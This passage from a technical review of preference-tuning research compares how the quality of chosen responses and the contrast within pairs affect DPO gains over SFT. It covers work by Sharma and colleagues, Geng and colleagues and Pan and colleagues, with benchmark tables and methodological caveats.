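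*Olmo 3* used both preference pairs labelled by model size and pairs labelled by a GPT judge. The two kinds improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked better than using either alone. This is good evidence that contrast is useful in practice, but it is not a test of weak responses, because a strong 32B model wrote the chosen responses in the size-labelled pairs.

### When better supervised data removes the gain

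The gain over SFT also depends on the quality of the SFT data. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared a strong model's preference labels with its answers as training data. They started from pretrained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and used the same ShareGPT prompts throughout.

The standard recipe first fine-tunes each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, it pairs GPT-3.5's answer with one from the fine-tuned model and has GPT-4 or Claude pick the better one. It then runs DPO on these pairs. This usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. The exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4's labels, which gained much less.

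They then dropped the labels and had GPT-4 or Claude answer the prompts. SFT on these answers matched or beat the standard recipe for every model. When they used the stronger answers in both stages, DPO added little or nothing to SFT. They conclude that AI feedback had mostly made up for weak SFT data.

The result suggests that good responses matter, but the first comparison suggests that contrast between better and worse responses matters too. The standard recipe's pairs contained no answers from a model stronger than GPT-3.5, yet DPO on them gained far more than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone. The labels must have added information about which answers were better. The measured gain may be somewhat inflated, because the same model labelled the pairs and graded the results with the same prompt.

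Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions to explain why the labels could not match the stronger answers. The teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training on pairs of the student's own actions improved the student, but copying the teacher worked better because the student rarely sampled anything good enough to reinforce.

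They warn against applying the result to human labels. People may recognise a thorough answer without having the time or knowledge to write one, so their demonstrations can be much worse than the answers they prefer. A strong language model can usually write the answer it would prefer, and writing it may even cost less than comparing two long responses.

### Whether the findings fit together

These results may be compatible if the quality of the chosen responses matters most while they are worse than the model's own, and contrast matters more once they are no longer worse. The experiments by Geng and colleagues fit this explanation. Those by Pan and colleagues are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues published reward scores for the datasets but not for the SFT model's answers to the same prompts, so the low-ranked responses on UltraFeedback may have been better or worse than what the checkpoint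 would have written. The AlpacaEval 2 score also rose up to the best responses without levelling off.

The starting model can affect the score more than the source of the preference pairs does. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs built from their own responses and on pairs built from each other's. Llama scored 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's, while Mistral scored 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the pairs changed each score by 2.6 points, but the two models stayed more than 20 points apart.

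Skill at the particular task makes a clearer difference. The small models in the delta-learning experiments were weak on average, but some beat Tülu 3 8B SFT on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.2 for the SFT model. The next table groups the 11 benchmarks by whether the model that wrote the chosen responses beat the SFT model, and gives the average gain from DPO in each group.

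| Chosen writer | Writer no better than the SFT model | Writer better than the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +1.4 (10 benchmarks) | +8.7 (1 benchmark) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.3 (7 benchmarks) | +8.4 (4 benchmarks) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +2.6 (4 benchmarks) | +8.1 (7 benchmarks) |

Most of the improvement came on tasks where the model that wrote the responses outscored the SFT model. Gains on other tasks were smaller but mostly positive, and some were substantial. GSM8K rose by 5.5 points with responses from Llama 3.2 3B, even though that model scores slightly below the SFT model on the benchmark. This partly supports both sides, since contrast between responses can take a model past the one that wrote them, but responses from a stronger model seem to help more. Comparing the two groups of tasks isn't a clean test, because MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA also rose the most with the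 original Tülu 3 data. This checkpoint may simply have had the most room to improve on those benchmarks.

The loss also matters. With GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, SFT on the chosen responses recovered only about a fifth of the gain from APO-zero. Geng and colleagues also got gains from weak pairs with SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, so those gains do not depend on DPO. Nobody has rerun the comparison of chosen quality and gap with a loss that controls whether the chosen response becomes more likely. Under such a loss, the 72B model's responses might have helped even when paired with the 32B model's.

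The two studies also measure quality differently. Pan and colleagues use the score from one reward model, while Geng and colleagues use ratings from GPT-4o. A gap of 0.55 on one scale has no known equivalent on the other, so nobody can check whether the smallest gaps in the first study were already large enough for the gain to level off.

Pan et al. defend the Skywork reward model by reporting that it disagreed with a language-model judge on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and that training on its choices gave better results. He et al. used the same reward model and starting checkpoint but found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B worked better. The "best" responses in these experiments are therefore the ones Skywork scores highest, and another judge might have ranked the five responses differently.
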